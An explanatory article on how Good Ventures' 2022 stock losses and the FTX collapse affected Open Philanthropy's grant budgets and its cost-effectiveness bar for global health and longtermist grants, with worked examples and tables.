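# Good Ventures' 2022 asset losses and Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants

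## How much money did Good Ventures lose in 2022, and why?

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, in areas including malaria, farm animal welfare and AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In 2022 technology shares fell steeply, and the wealth behind those grants lost almost half its value. Open Philanthropy reported the loss only as a percentage, but a crude estimate, worked out below, is more than $10 billion.

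### Who owns the money and who picks the grants

Moskovitz helped launch Facebook in 2004 with his roommate Mark Zuckerberg, and in 2008 he started Asana, which sells project management software. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) traces his fortune to Facebook, now called Meta. He and Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011. They also co-founded Open Philanthropy, according to the TIME profile quoted in Good Ventures' *TIME100 Philanthropy 2025*.

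Open Philanthropy began as a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff choose the causes, investigate possible grantees and recommend grants, while Moskovitz and Tuna supply the money and make the final decisions. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that "we're not a foundation" and that Open Philanthropy does not ultimately control what happens to the couple's personal resources. The two bodies are more closely connected than that suggests, since Tuna is president of Open Philanthropy's board, and in the very early days staff got a grant approved by emailing her. Good Ventures itself is close to a legal shell. Its tax return for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated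 as Private Foundation*, lists no employee earning more than $50,000 and shows a payment of $14.4 million to an outside firm for grant administration.

Share prices matter so much here because Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away virtually all their money within their lifetimes, whereas many foundations try to last forever and live off their returns. Open Philanthropy therefore budgets against a finite sum, which it calls its available assets. This is all the wealth that its main donors are likely to give through it, whether they still own it personally or have already put it in a foundation. If that sum halves and prices do not recover, total future grants must also fall by about half. Moskovitz made his money by founding two companies, and shares in them made up much of the sum.

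### Plans at the peak, and the fall

At the top of the market Open Philanthropy was planning for rapid growth. Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported over $400 million of recommended grants in 2021 and aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025. In dollars that meant something like $800 million and then $1.2 billion a year. (Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and at that time ran it jointly with Alexander Berger.)

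The market had fallen by the middle of 2022. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, a record but well short of a doubling. Partway through the year, it had cut its planned giving to GiveWell's charities. It expected to recommend a little over $700 million in 2023 and no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. Total grantmaking therefore still grew, but the losses kept it from growing as fast as planned.

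Over the next two years, Open Philanthropy described its assets four times, each time comparing them with their level at the end of 2021. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Date | Change since end of 2021 | Left of every $100 | Rise needed to regain $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | down about 40% | $60 | 67% |
| End of 2022 | down almost half | a little over $50 | just under 100% |
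| Late 2023 | down about a third | $67 | 50% |
| March 2024 | down about 25% | $75 | 33% |

In March 2024, Berger wrote that available assets "fell by half and then recovered half their losses". For every $100 at the end of 2021, the assets fell to $50 and then regained $25, reaching $75. That 50% rise from the low was a very good return for fifteen months, but it still left assets a quarter below the level on which Open Philanthropy had based its plans.

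Grants explain very little of the drop. Berger attributed it to the stock market and added that the donors' intentions had not changed.

The fortunes of Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, together peaked at close to $50 billion. Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's at $24 billion in mid-2022, which leaves about $25 billion for Moskovitz. A loss of almost half of that would be around $12 billion. This estimate is rough because the two fortunes may have peaked at different times, and estimates of personal wealth leave out money already in foundations.

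### Meta, Asana and everything else

Meta's shares were down more than 60% for the year when Bloomberg (2022) reported in December on losses in technology founders' charitable funds. Berger attributed "much — but by no means all" of the volatility in Open Philanthropy's assets to Meta.

Arithmetic supports the second half of that phrase. If every other holding had kept its value, Meta would have had to make up about four-fifths of the total at the start for its fall of 60-odd percent to halve that total. Karnofsky wrote in November 2022 that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people seemed to assume. If he was right, their other holdings must have fallen hard too.

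The most obvious possible cause is Asana, whose shares fell from about $75 at the end of 2021 to about $14 a year later, a loss of roughly four-fifths and much worse than Meta's. In September 2022, Asana announced that Moskovitz, then its chief executive, would buy $350 million of new shares at $18.16 each. By the end of December, those shares had lost about a quarter of their value. Even if Asana had made up only a fifth of available assets at the end of 2021, its fall alone would have reduced the total by 16%.

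The one-fifth figure is only an illustration, because Open Philanthropy's annual reviews do not give Asana's share of the assets or of the losses, and Berger's account mentions only Meta. The foundation's accounts show that Good Ventures Foundation held $37.9 million of Asana stock at the end of June 2023, well under 1% of its assets. Any effect Asana had on the total therefore came almost entirely through shares that Moskovitz owned himself.

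Something similar probably holds for Meta. Bloomberg found that several founders had left their foundations heavily invested in their own companies. Jensen Huang's foundation had 99.9% of its money in Nvidia, and Larry Page's had more than half in Alphabet. By Bloomberg's analysis, such bets may have cost the charities of a half dozen very rich Americans as much as $10 billion in 2022. Good Ventures' assets were more spread out. In June 2022, shares in all companies combined made up 22% of its assets, and most of the rest was in bonds, cash, private equity, hedge funds and similar investments. Even if all those shares had been in Meta, which is unlikely, the foundation would have been far less exposed than its founder.

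### Three numbers for one fortune

In November 2022, just after FTX failed, Karnofsky warned against relying on public reports of the couple's net worth. He wrote that they gave a "substantially understated picture" of the available resources, partly because they omitted money already in foundations. Moskovitz corrected him in part, replying on Twitter that Bloomberg's figure looked pretty close, though it was missing "3B or so of foundation assets", and that the Forbes figure was about half of Bloomberg's.

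The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. If Bloomberg's estimate were $12 billion, to pick a figure for illustration, adding the foundations would bring the true total to $15 billion. Bloomberg would have counted 80% of that, and Forbes, at $6 billion, only 40%. Karnofsky's "substantially" is fair when applied to Forbes's estimate but too strong for Bloomberg's. The exchange shows that two respectable trackers could differ by a factor of two on the same man's wealth in the same month, a gap as large as the loss people were using them to measure.

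The foundation's tax filings look like firmer ground. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* collects them, for financial years that end in June:

| Year to June | Total assets | Gifts received | Paid out for charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.38 billion | $270 million | $168 million |
| 2022 | $4.00 billion | $170 million | $344 million |
| 2023 | $5.86 billion | $1,911 million | $338 million |
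| 2024 | $7.94 billion | $801 million | $377 million |

The table shows Good Ventures' assets falling by 9% in the year to June 2022 and then rising by almost half, while Open Philanthropy was telling grantees that its resources had collapsed. The fall looks small partly because the year started in July 2021 and so includes the last months of the boom. The foundation's mix of investments also limited the loss. Its net assets fell by about $650 million more than its income and spending account for. The difference, about 15% of what it had at the start of the year, was presumably unrealised losses on investments.

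Good Ventures' total assets jumped in 2023 because Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.907 billion of listed securities on 15 June. Without them, its total assets would have been about $3.96 billion, slightly lower than the year before. The gift increased the foundation's assets by about half but did not change available assets, because Open Philanthropy had already been counting those shares.

The three figures are therefore not interchangeable. The foundation's balance sheet covers only what the couple have already given it, so its total jumps whenever they give more. A rich-list estimate covers what they still own, and drops when they give. Available assets include both, so only this figure tracks how much Open Philanthropy can expect to spend, but it is also the only one that no outsider can check. Grants also go through channels other than the foundation, which paid out around $340 million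 a year in 2022 and 2023, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy recommended. Differences in timing are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

American private foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, which for Good Ventures Foundation came to $197 million after adjustments in the year to June 2023. It distributed $338 million. The couple's own plans, rather than the legal minimum, determined how much it gave, and those plans depended on the larger pool of assets.

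### From Meta shares to AI shares

Moskovitz has been selling Meta gradually, and in March 2024 Berger wrote that Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy were less exposed to Meta's share price, though still somewhat exposed. The gift of June 2023 looks like a step in this process. The foundation's tax return does not name the company whose shares he gave, but it shows that during the year the foundation sold about $2.01 billion of listed securities that had originally cost $235 million. The taxable gain was $1.78 billion, while the foundation's own books showed a gain of only $7.4 million on everything it sold. This happens when a foundation sells donated shares almost immediately, because the taxable gain is measured from what the donor paid and the book gain from the price on the day of the gift. Shares worth nearly $2 billion that had cost their owner very little were most likely a founder's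 shares in Meta. Two weeks after the gift, the foundation's list of stocks did not include Meta.

On 30 June 2023 the foundation's five largest positions in listed companies were Microsoft ($281 million), Nvidia ($278 million), the chipmaker TSMC ($226 million), Alphabet ($193 million) and ASML ($135 million), which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Together they came to $1.11 billion, or 46% of the foundation's corporate stock and 19% of all its assets. An index fund would also have held plenty of Microsoft and Alphabet, but it would have held even more Apple, then the most valuable company in the world. The foundation held $7 million of Apple, so somebody had chosen to lean towards AI and the hardware it runs on.

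Moskovitz was also an early backer of Anthropic, the AI developer, according to the forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. In it Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, described his own policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and thought that Moskovitz's was similar. The foundation's 2023 return doesn't list Anthropic by name among its stocks, so it doesn't show the size of Moskovitz's stake. He may have held the stake personally, or it may have been part of the $173 million that the foundation reported as venture capital without itemising it.

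Less information is available for more recent years. In November 2025, Fortune put Moskovitz's own fortune at $10 billion, under a headline about a $20 billion fortune that the couple were giving away. The difference could be the foundation's assets, which Granted AI, a website that compiles data on funders, puts at $10.1 billion in an undated figure. If these figures are about right, the foundation now holds around half of the couple's wealth, and its investments matter as much to future grants as Moskovitz's personal holdings.

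Good Ventures is also "eager to accelerate their giving", according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter reported over $1 billion of grants in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. The total is close to the $1.2 billion implied by the plans made at the peak only because it includes the other donors' money.

One new rule limits how much AI investments can add to this budget. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies as part of its grantmaking. In October 2026 it committed to give any equity it receives from these investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. The commitment does not cover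 a portfolio of Nvidia and Microsoft shares, or a stake that Moskovitz bought for himself years earlier.

On this evidence, the dependence on a single company has weakened a great deal, and a milder dependence on one industry has partly replaced it. It is hard to tell how mild, because the detailed list of holdings is more than three years old and covers only the foundation. A fall in AI shares would probably do less damage to the couple's own wealth than Meta's fall did in 2022, but it could hit other donors at the same time. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) took this projection as a sign that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

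## How does a fall in assets raise the bar for grants?

Open Philanthropy's bar is the lowest value for money at which it will fund a grant. It had already raised the bar once before FTX collapsed. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022), published four months before the collapse, explained why, describing how a smaller fortune leads to a higher bar. The post concerns the global health and wellbeing portfolio, which covers global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and similar causes.

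### One list, funded from the top

Suppose Open Philanthropy knew, as nobody actually could, every grant it could make over the next 50 years and how much good each would do per dollar. It would rank the grants and set aside money for each in turn, starting with the best, until the money ran out. The bar is how much good the last funded grant would do per dollar. With less money, the funding would run out higher up the list, so the bar would be higher.

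The 50-year limit reflects Moskovitz and Tuna's plan to give within their lifetimes. Grants from different years compete for the same money, so comparing them requires adjusting for investment returns. At 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $2 million in a decade. A $2 million grant in 2032 therefore uses the same resources as a $1 million grant in 2022, and Open Philanthropy (2022) would rank the two equally if they did about the same amount of good.

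Open Philanthropy rates grants against the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Each dollar of a grant rated 1000x does as much good as giving that person $1,000. In a technical post of November 2021, Open Philanthropy assumed that a dollar is worth 100 times more to a person who is 100 times poorer, so cash given to very poor people rates roughly 100x. It valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a charity that can save a year of healthy life for $100 rates 1000x. These ratings measure benefits to humans, and Open Philanthropy did not use them to compare health grants with farm animal welfare or with work on the far future.

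The list below is an invented example. Each grant costs $10 million, and the budget falls from $50 million to $30 million, a 40% drop that matches the fall in available assets by July 2022.

| Grant | Rating | Running total | Budget of $50 million | Budget of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria research, first $10 million | 2000x | $10 million | funded | funded |
| Clean air advocacy | 1500x | $20 million | funded | funded |
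| Bed nets, region A | 1100x | $30 million | funded | funded (the bar) |
| Bed nets, region B | 1000x | $40 million | funded | no |
| Bed nets, region C | 950x | $50 million | funded (the bar) | no |
| Bed nets, region D | 900x | $60 million | no | no |
| Malaria research, next $10 million | 500x | $70 million | no | no |

A 40% budget cut raises the bar by 16%, from 950x to 1100x. The funder does only about 30% less good, because the grants it drops are the least cost-effective ones. The whole cut comes from bed nets, whose funding falls from $30 million to $10 million, while funding for research and advocacy stays the same.

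### Why bed nets lose more than research

Berger and Favaloro expected the same lopsidedness in their real portfolio. In their example, a bed net charity might achieve 1100x with its first $10 million and 1000x with the next, because it can buy more nets for a place with slightly less malaria. A charity researching new malaria treatments might achieve 2000x with its first $10 million but only 500x with the next, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

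They also considered a bar that moves from 950x to 1050x. The bed net charity would lose its second $10 million, which is half its funding. The research charity would lose nothing, because its first $10 million is far above both bars and its second is well below both. A programme's loss depends on how much of its funding is near the bar, and a good programme that can absorb a lot of money will usually have plenty there.

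By 2023, GiveWell's charities were exposed to cuts for two further reasons. First, GiveWell expected to raise about $421 million from other donors in 2024. Berger and Oehlsen assumed that those donors would cover GiveWell's best opportunities anyway, leaving Open Philanthropy to pay for grants closer to the bar. Second, Open Philanthropy had already promised its own programme staff about 75% of what it expected to spend internally on the portfolio in 2024, so GiveWell's allocation was one of the few large sums it could still change. Berger and Oehlsen admitted that the leadership would probably judge some grants within the promised budgets to be below the new bar.

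### The 8–10% rule

Since the full list doesn't exist, Open Philanthropy had to estimate how fast to spend. Waiting lets investments grow and gives researchers time to find better grants. But the best opportunities shrink as child mortality and poverty decline, and other funders may fund them first. Open Philanthropy ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which tries many random combinations of such factors, and concluded that it should spend roughly 8–10% of its remaining assets each year.

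The percentage applies only to money intended for charities like those GiveWell recommends. For every $100 of that money, the rule implies $8–10 of grants in the coming year. If the $100 shrinks to $60, the rule implies $4.80–6. Staff then look for the bar at which the year's qualifying grants add up to that amount.

How far the bar moves depends on how quickly extra money loses value as funding grows. In 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled the value of the marginal dollar to GiveWell's charities as proportional to S^(−0.375), where S is their expected funding. Doubling S lowers the bar by about 23% (2^(−0.375) ≈ 0.77). Cutting S by 40% raises it by about 21% (0.6^(−0.375) ≈ 1.21), which would take a bar of 1000x to around 1200x. In July 2022 Berger and Favaloro put the bar at 1100–1200x. This match somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because other donors' money had not necessarily fallen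 by 40%, and the new bar also reflected a run of unexpectedly good finds by GiveWell.

Berger and Favaloro called the analysis "very rough, abstract, assumptions-driven". It treated all kinds of health and wellbeing grants alike and assumed that value for money declines at the same rate however fast spending grows. The second assumption can't be right, because a funder that quadruples its budget in a year has less time to build programmes than one that does so over a decade, and so has to fund much weaker ones. In 2021 Open Philanthropy hoped to share the analysis and code, and in July 2022 it still hoped to publish within a year.

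The ratings are rough too. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that either the bar or the estimates it compared with the bar were within a factor of two of the correct values. For a bar of 1000x, a factor of two in either direction gives a range of 500x to 2000x, which includes almost every value the bar has had since.

Small mistakes in the budget do little harm, however. Open Philanthropy estimated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would do only as much harm as wasting $5 million. The misplaced money would still do nearly as much good as it would have done elsewhere, so the model could support anything from $250 million to $450 million for 2022. Open Philanthropy committed early to $350 million, the middle of the range, so that other donors' gifts would not simply replace its own.

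### From 1000x to 2000x

The 2021 bar was "roughly 1,000x", the same number as in 2019 but an easier standard. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a year of healthy life, which raised the ratings of health charities. The 2019 bar would have been about 1,300x in the new units. Open Philanthropy had relaxed the standard by about a fifth, partly because its assets had grown. Even the higher bar of July 2022 was less demanding than the 2019 bar.

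In October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen announced a much bigger rise, to slightly over 2000x, or about $50 per year of healthy life. They gave three reasons. Available assets were still down by about a third. Open Philanthropy was also shifting its plans towards global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics, which left less for health and wellbeing than it had expected. And its newer programmes, in areas such as South Asian air quality and global aid policy, had found grants that ranked near the top of the list and pushed others down.

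A reader asked why the answer was slightly over 2000x rather than 1800x or 2200x, and whether a background analysis existed. The question was fair because Berger and Oehlsen had not said how much each reason contributed.

The fall in assets probably explains, directly, well under half of the rise in the bar. On the 2021 formula, losing a third of the money would raise a bar of 1000x to about 1160x. Open Philanthropy assumed that returns to research and advocacy diminish faster, roughly logarithmically, which would raise the bar to 1500x. The timing also suggests a limited direct effect, because the bar nearly doubled between July 2022 and late 2023 even though assets were higher at the end of that period. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the losses also helped prompt the shift between portfolios, and this indirect effect is harder to judge.

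### What happened to GiveWell's charities

The bar's effect is clearest in the grants to GiveWell's recommended charities, because Open Philanthropy announced a total for them each time.

| Announced | Period | Allocation | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2021 | $300 million | about 1000x |
| November 2021 | 2022 and 2023 (tentative) | $500 million a year | about 1000x |
| July 2022 | 2022 | $350 million | 1100–1200x |
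| October 2023 | 2023–2025 | $300 million, or $100 million a year | slightly over 2000x |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $175 million | about 2000x |
| July 2026 | 2026 (replacing the $175 million) | $1 billion | about 1000x |
| November 2026 | 2027 and 2028 | $3.5 billion | no new figure |

The 2022 allocation was 30% below the plan, although the theory predicted a cut larger than the 40% fall in assets. The cut was smaller than predicted because GiveWell was on course to find at least $600 million of grants at least eight times as good as cash transfers, while Open Philanthropy had expected it to find about $430 million.

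Nothing offset the second cut, and at the new annual rate GiveWell's charities got $450 million over 2022 and 2023 instead of the planned $1 billion. Open Philanthropy expected to keep its total health and wellbeing spending at roughly the 2021 level, yet its funding for GiveWell's charities fell to a third of the 2021 amount, much as the argument about bed nets would suggest. GiveWell had anticipated the drop. Its *Responses to Board comments* (2023) recorded a median forecast of $400 million over the three years, with about a 25% chance of as little as $5 million a year in 2024 and 2025.

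The abandoned plan also did some damage, because it gave donors reason to think that GiveWell had more money than it could use. When Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced the tentative $500 million a year, GiveWell was planning to hold about $110 million over to 2022 because it expected to find better uses for it then. Beasley (2021), in *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*, reported a backlash. By July 2022, GiveWell was short of money. GiveWell (2022) expected to raise $500–600 million and to find up to $750 million of grants above its existing threshold of six times the value of cash, and it planned to raise that threshold to ten times.

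Berger wrote for Open Philanthropy that month that he felt "some responsibility for the gap." He thought that news of the $500 million plan, together with GiveWell's decision to hold money over, had led some donors to wait. A big funder's forecast can thus discourage other donors from giving, even if the money never arrives. Berger still believed it had been right to share the projection with GiveWell, but said that Open Philanthropy should have stressed how tentative it was.

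### The bar comes back down

By December 2025 Good Ventures' available assets had risen about 50% since the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). That would put them roughly back at their late 2021 level. But the bar had fallen only from about 2100x to about 2000x, partly because newer programmes, including one on lead exposure, kept finding strong grants. Since the bar stayed near its peak after the assets recovered, the losses alone probably don't explain why it was so high.

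GiveWell's allocation still rose, to $175 million, largely because Coefficient Giving had changed how it converted GiveWell's ratings into its own. Researchers at the two organisations had assessed samples of each other's grants in 2022 and again in 2025. The revised conversion made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, a larger change than the shortfall expected in 2023. Berger and Oehlsen had expected GiveWell's marginal grants that year to fall perhaps 0–30% short of their bar, and GiveWell (2023) listed that possible gap among the reasons for its smaller allocation.

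Coefficient Giving later reversed this policy, announcing in July in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that the bar would fall to about 1000x. The main reason was that it expected much more future funding, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. If others will soon fund less cost-effective grants, there is less reason to save for those grants and more reason to fund today's. Progress in AI was another reason to spend sooner, since it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid later. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the expected money depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never appear.

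A lower bar should bring more money to bed nets, and it quickly did. Coefficient Giving put $212 million into a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest grant it had ever announced. Its share was more than twice what all of GiveWell's charities had been getting in a year under the 2023 commitment. GiveWell's own threshold was back at six times its benchmark, and GiveWell estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that this might allow an extra $90 million of grants in 2026.

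In July, Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. The three-year total of $4.5 billion is about four times what GiveWell's charities had been promised over the previous decade. Reid attributed the increase primarily to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster, which was the third reason given in July. Finding enough good grants may now be a tighter limit than money. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, out of the $1 billion it had set aside for the year.

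## How was the bar for AI safety grants reset after FTX collapsed?

Open Philanthropy had no numerical bar like 1000x for AI safety grants. These grants belonged to its longtermist portfolio, which also covered biosecurity and work to build up effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Grantmakers used general guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. Open Philanthropy raised the bar for health grants in July 2022, after the market fell, but it didn't announce a higher bar for longtermist grants until FTX failed that November.

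### The pause of November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A day earlier, Karnofsky (2022) had responded to questions about FTX in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, writing that the money Open Philanthropy directed had no exposure to the company. But FTX's founders had quickly become major funders of organisations that Open Philanthropy also funded, chiefly through the FTX Future Fund, which made grants on AI safety, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future.

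Karnofsky expected the bar to rise for three reasons. With FTX's money gone, Open Philanthropy would be choosing among more applicants and could fund a smaller share of them. Its own assets had fallen with the market. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending had also been growing, which would have been reason to raise the bar even if neither FTX nor Open Philanthropy had lost money.

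He did not yet know whether the new bar would hurt a lot of projects or only a few, so Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments until he did. He hoped the pause would last about a month. Open Philanthropy would still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar, especially small ones. It would also honour existing commitments and pay to prevent serious disruption to its core grantees' work. Applications stayed open, but in most cases staff would not evaluate new ones until the pause ended.

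The pause lasted about seven weeks and ended around the new year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) explained what had replaced the old guidance.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

Open Philanthropy set the new bar using a ranked list of past grants. The head of each longtermist team ranked nearly all the grants the team had made over the previous 18 months, using rough impact estimates and a good deal of intuition. Karnofsky merged these rankings into one list, mostly deferring to the team heads. The list also included some grants by FTX-linked funders, since those funders' grantees might now apply to Open Philanthropy.

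When comparing two grants, rankers were supposed to put first the one Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. Taken literally, this rule favours big grants, because a very good $10 million grant achieves more than a slightly better $10,000 one. Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar was the better test, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway. The rankers split some grants into parts, so that the first $1 million for a project could rank far above the next $1 million, which meant an organisation could clear the bar and still get less than before.

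FTX also affected the ranking of grants for a reason unrelated to budgets. In a comment collected in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that people should value effective altruism community building less than before, because one of its biggest apparent successes had turned out to do harm. He called this "a factor in how we recently ranked grants", so some community-building grants may have ranked lower as a result.

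Open Philanthropy then estimated how much it could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. It guessed that 30–50% of its total money was longtermist, compared with about 30% of its past funding. Next, it divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and compared the cost of stopping at different tiers with the yearly budget. It decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could also be funded if they did not take too long to investigate, with the understanding that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and "pragmatic".

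### What would have cleared the new bar

Measured in dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Since only some tier 5 grants would get money, Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the old grantmaking would have qualified. He added that the other 45% had not been bad grants.

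Karnofsky did not publish the total in dollars. A reader, Haydn Belfield, counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021 in Open Philanthropy's public database, worth about $235 million. Based on that total, about $129 million would have qualified and $106 million would not.

Belfield's list also shows that the percentages are a poor guide to how many grantees fell below the bar, because the ten largest grants made up more than half the money, while the smallest was $2,400. A single $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, was about 17% of the total. If the rankers had moved that grant across the tier 4 line, the 40% figure would have become either 57% or 23%, depending on which side it started.

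### How long the money had to last

The yearly budget depends on a standard formula. If a funder starts with capital *K* and earns a real return *r* (the return after inflation), the yearly spending that uses up the money in exactly *n* years is

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Karnofsky gave the results for 20 years, 50 years and forever, at a real return of 5%. The table adds two shorter periods.

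| Money lasts | Yearly spending as a share of initial capital | From $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23% | $231 million |
| 10 years | 13% | $130 million |
| 20 years | 8% | $80 million |
| 50 years | 5.5% | $55 million |
| Forever | just under 5% | just under $50 million |

Spending the money over 20 years instead of 50 raises yearly spending by less than half, because even over 20 years investment returns pay for much of it. Karnofsky therefore thought the choice between 20 and 50 years hardly mattered. Spending the money over five years instead of 20 nearly triples yearly spending.

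He also wrote that under the new policy, spending "can roughly double" before reaching the 20-year pace. He did not give the actual rate, but doubling to reach 8% implies a rate of about 4%. If so, Open Philanthropy was spending less than its longtermist money could be expected to earn, and at that pace the money would never run out. For comparison, its model for health charities called for spending 8–10% of remaining assets each year.

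As a rough check, Belfield's count works out at $157 million a year, which is 4% of about $3.9 billion. If that $3.9 billion was 30–50% of total assets, the total was between $8 billion and $13 billion. The top of that range is close to the roughly $13 billion left of Moskovitz's estimated fortune after the losses, although that estimate excludes money already in foundations.

Karnofsky kept the spending rate low on purpose. He expected the number of good grants to grow faster than capital for a few years, and wanted to fund them without raising the bar again. In the long run, he hoped to be on course to spend the money within 20 years, by which time other funders might have arrived. By early 2025, Good Ventures was approaching the pace it needed to spend everything within its founders' lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025).

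### How much was the market and how much was FTX?

An annual rate of 4% makes it hard to attribute most of the change to the market. Even after losing almost half its assets, Open Philanthropy could afford its existing longtermist grants and more. Berger wrote in his review of 2022 that the main limit on longtermist spending had historically been the supply of good opportunities. In January, Karnofsky explained the "much higher" bar by the decline in other funding and the growth of the field, and mentioned the market only by quoting his November post.

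Berger set out the fullest argument in March 2024. He thought a fall in assets should mainly reduce health grants because more of them are close to the bar, which is also why it affects bed nets more than research. Grants on catastrophic risks vary much more in value.

The loss of FTX, by contrast, made spending on catastrophic risks more attractive. Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut expected future funding for the field by more than half. When Open Philanthropy lacks clear data about a field, it assumes that returns are logarithmic. If total funding is *F*, the good done is proportional to ln *F*, and the good done by one more dollar is proportional to 1/*F*. A 1% drop in funding therefore makes the marginal dollar about 1% more valuable, and halving the funding doubles its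 value.

We can use the same rule to compare the two losses. In the invented example below, the field expects $24 billion from FTX and $16 billion from Open Philanthropy.

| What happens | Expected funding | Value of the marginal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | $40 billion | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy's assets halve | $32 billion | 1.25 |
| FTX collapses | $16 billion | 2.5 |
| Both | $8 billion | 5 |

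The loss of FTX alone would have mattered far more than the market decline alone. But their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, because halving Open Philanthropy's assets is much more serious once it is nearly the only funder left. We therefore can't determine exactly how much each contributed. Still, judging by the low spending rate and Karnofsky's own summary, FTX and the growth of the field explain most of the higher longtermist bar, and the market was a secondary cause.

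Part of the rise reversed an earlier drop, because expectations of FTX money had made the old bar unusually low. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy agreed to help buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford, when FTX's huge commitments made resources look abundant and "lowered our own bar". He did not think a grant was a mistake just because it fell below the new bar. He reasoned that if a funder lost half its expected money and all its past grants still met the higher bar, it had been too cautious before.

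Benjamin Todd, another reader, asked whether the marginal grant now had to do two or three times as much good. Karnofsky had no good answer, and said that the difficulty of putting numbers on longtermist grants was a large part of why he had used a ranking. The logarithmic rule gives a rough answer. It implies that the amount of money that clears the bar is inversely proportional to the bar's height, so if 55% of the old dollars still qualify, the bar is about 1.8 times as high as before. If 70% or 40% qualify, it is 1.4 or 2.5 times as high. These figures are only as good as the rule and the ranking, but they are similar to the doubling of the health bar in 2023. They don't fit well with Berger's view that few catastrophic-risk grants are close to the bar, because if he was right, the bar must have risen by more than this to exclude 45% of the money.

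### A higher bar and a bigger budget

The day after Karnofsky's November post, a commenter, Will Aldred, suggested moving some of the health money to longtermist causes because FTX's collapse had upset the balance between them. After fifty votes, forum readers were almost evenly split. Open Philanthropy began its own review of the balance in late 2022, and its conclusion was closer to Aldred's view: extra money should go to catastrophic risks if good enough grants existed. Its reasons included the loss of FTX and progress in AI. AI risk was now getting plenty of public attention but still little philanthropic money, and governments had become more willing to act on it.

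Open Philanthropy therefore decided to keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. It could do both if the number of good projects grew quickly. Berger estimated that fundable opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If $86 million of the old $157 million a year cleared the new bar, based on Belfield's count, growth of 50% a year would raise that to $194 million after two years and $291 million after three. That is nearly double the old total, without funding anything below the bar. Projects that FTX had been supporting would add to these figures.

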